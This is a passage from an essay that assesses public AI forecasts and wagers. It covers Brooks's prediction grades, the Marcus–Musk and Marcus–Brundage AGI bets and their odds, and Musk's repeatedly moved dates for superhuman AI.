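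Brooks has also added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a company seems to have achieved something ahead of his date but has not delivered what everyone was promising. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on remote staff for help, much as Google's Duplex relied on people to make some of its calls. The distinction is fair, but it lets the forecaster reject successes that count against him. Brooks has not always used it that way, since he decided to count services with remote operators for his forecast about taxis in 50 cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

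The list is still good evidence against the forecasts he was criticising. In 2018 many people thought his dates were much too late, but by his own account most of his errors were dates that proved too early. The list is weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen, because he committed himself to that with so few of his dates.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029. The next day the cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

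- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to someone who is not an expert;
- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into symbols that a computer can check.

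Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate programs would not count as general.

Marcus gave several reasons for doubt. Musk had said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and had repeated much the same claim every year since. Marcus also said that AI learned from common situations but failed in rare ones, and that it still lacked trustworthy solutions for common sense, reasoning and language, among other things. He thought seven years might be too short to invent the missing methods and turn them into products.

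Other people added to the stake, which reached $500,000 within a week, but Musk did not take the bet. Marcus (2022) and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa accused him in *Fortune* of misleading the public about how far the field still had to go.

He may have missed a good bet, since he needed AI to do only three of the five tasks and could have won even if no robot could cook. By January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five tasks before 2030. They put the novel task at 99% and the proofs task at 90%. A judge who took "reliably" and "bug-free" literally might be harder to satisfy than these figures suggest. But if the forecasters are right, Marcus set his original bar too low to support his conclusion about 2029.

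### The bet with Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, agreed to bet against Marcus. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In that case, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

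At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. According to the announcement, the odds reflect his "strong confidence" and should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. They are only a rough guide to Brundage's beliefs too, because both men will donate their full stakes whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. A 91% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01 if he wins and 0.83 if he loses, compared with 0.69 and 0.03 for the Metaculus forecast.

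A panel of judges chosen by both men will decide. They may count a task that nobody has attempted if they think it was feasible with modest resources, which the terms put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Engineers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The two men left out physical tasks, including the earlier cooking task.

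Two of the ten tasks have little to do with language, namely mastering the basics of almost any new video game and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The table covers the other eight, with the book and the screenplay in one row.

| Task | What AI systems had shown by late 2026 | What the bet demands beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Answers to questions about pictures and video, with visual mistakes | A whole film, with no invented scenes |
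| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Good answers about passages thousands of words long | Reliable answers about a whole book without the help of reviews |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Fluent short biographies | No obvious inventions, and reliable sources for the facts |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Fluent drafts, some of which cited invented cases | No invented cases at all |
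| Write a bug-free program of over 10,000 lines from a plain description | Repairs to about 80% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified | A large new program with no faults |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Olympiad solutions at gold-medal standard | Success on 20 papers out of 20 |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book and an Oscar-calibre screenplay (two tasks) | Essays that earn high grades at school | Prize-level work with little or no human help |

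The novel task looks closest to being met. *2025 in AI predictions* judged at the end of 2025 that AI could "perhaps" pass it but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". Both are opinions rather than results from a trial under the bet's terms, and the judges need not rule until after the deadline.

Most of the remaining gap is in reliability. If a model writes briefs that cite 30 cases each, and each citation independently has a 99% chance of being genuine, only 74% of its briefs will be free of invented cases. The proof task is stricter, since a system that converts 95% of papers correctly has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row. Engineers can have a separate program look up every citation in a database of real cases, and the terms allow some tailoring of that kind.

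The harder obstacle for Brundage is that he needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. He would lose even if AI did all the other seven. One reader commented on the announcement that those three tasks demand more than AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. The objection has some force, because most people could not do any of the three. Brundage could lose even if a machine understood every film, novel and legal brief as well as an educated adult, so a win for Marcus would be little evidence that AI lacked human-level language understanding.

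Marcus's two wagers on AGI therefore test very different claims. Musk needed three tasks out of five by 2029, and Brundage needs eight out of ten by 2027, including at least one at the level of a major prize. Forecasters expected AI to meet the easier condition but not the harder one.

### Musk's shorter dates

Musk has since given several dates earlier than 2029:

- In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reports in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. That deadline passed at the end of 2025.
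- In October 2024 he said that AI would match any person at any task, "possibly within the next year or two", according to Mind Matters. Two years ran out in October 2026.
- In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", a remark recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*. He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". This forecast expires at the end of 2026.
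- In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be "no later than next year", according to Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*.

In his last two statements, made about a year apart, he went from "for sure" to "might" for the same deadline, the end of 2026. Between April 2024 and January 2026, he also moved his outer date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, a delay of 24 months in 21 months. His original 2029 date for AGI has not yet passed.

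These are extreme claims, and a single counterexample is enough to refute most of them. Marcus made this point about his and a partner's offer to bet $10 million against the April 2024 forecast. To win, he would only have had to find one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He wrote that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet either. Musk's staff did not reply when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks prominent predictions, grades the April 2024 forecast as "Missed" in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and AI's failures on ordinary office work in OSWorld 2.0 are enough to justify that grade.

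### What the two sides say now

Neither Marcus nor Brundage has publicly moved towards the other's position. At the end of 2025 Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. In 2025 Brundage expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Asked in 2026 how close AGI was, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities.

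Some researchers go further and argue that AGI already exists. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to a *Nature* essay that took this view in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that its supporters mistake high scores on known tasks for the ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. Marcus's bets are also lists of tasks, but they call for films and novels that the system has not met before. He and Brundage also agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus couldn't easily dismiss a win for Brundage as one more benchmark result.

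### Which errors each side made

The sceptics' worst errors were about fluent language and particular tests. Kapor doubted that a machine could learn enough from text to pass for human, but models trained mostly on text later did so in short conversations. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus wrote that deep learning was not nearly as good at reading or language comprehension as at recognising objects, and that this had scarcely changed in about five years.

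In the same year, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The list included more than 80% on every subject in MMLU and more than 90% on MATH without a calculator. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reports that one of them later said they would probably lose because his timelines had been too long. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, reported in August 2026 that its author's January forecast for time horizons on software tasks had also looked too cautious by March.

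Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake when they assumed that a system that talks well can be trusted to finish a job. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport also describes a case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Similarly, an early version of ChatGPT gave Brooks detailed instructions for programming an Apple computer using functions that did not exist, though their names looked just like those of real ones.

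Counts of hits and misses exaggerate the difference between the two sides. Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, listed high-confidence forecasts for 2025, including that AGI would not arrive and that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet. By his own count, 16 of 17 came true. But the first of these amounts to a NET date, and most forecasters would have said the same. Its success shows that his judgement was better than Musk's, but not that it was better than average. On the other side, AI Forecast Ledger counts only one success among its five settled forecasts, but it deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which are the most likely to be too early.

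Sceptics have the better record on when machines would match people at everything and how soon an assistant could work unsupervised. People who expected fast progress have usually been closer on when machines would converse fluently or reach a given exam score. Reading a novel falls between these two groups of tasks because it requires both understanding the book and answering reliably. In 2022 Marcus predicted that AI would still be unable to do this in 2029, and this is the most likely of his language forecasts to be wrong.
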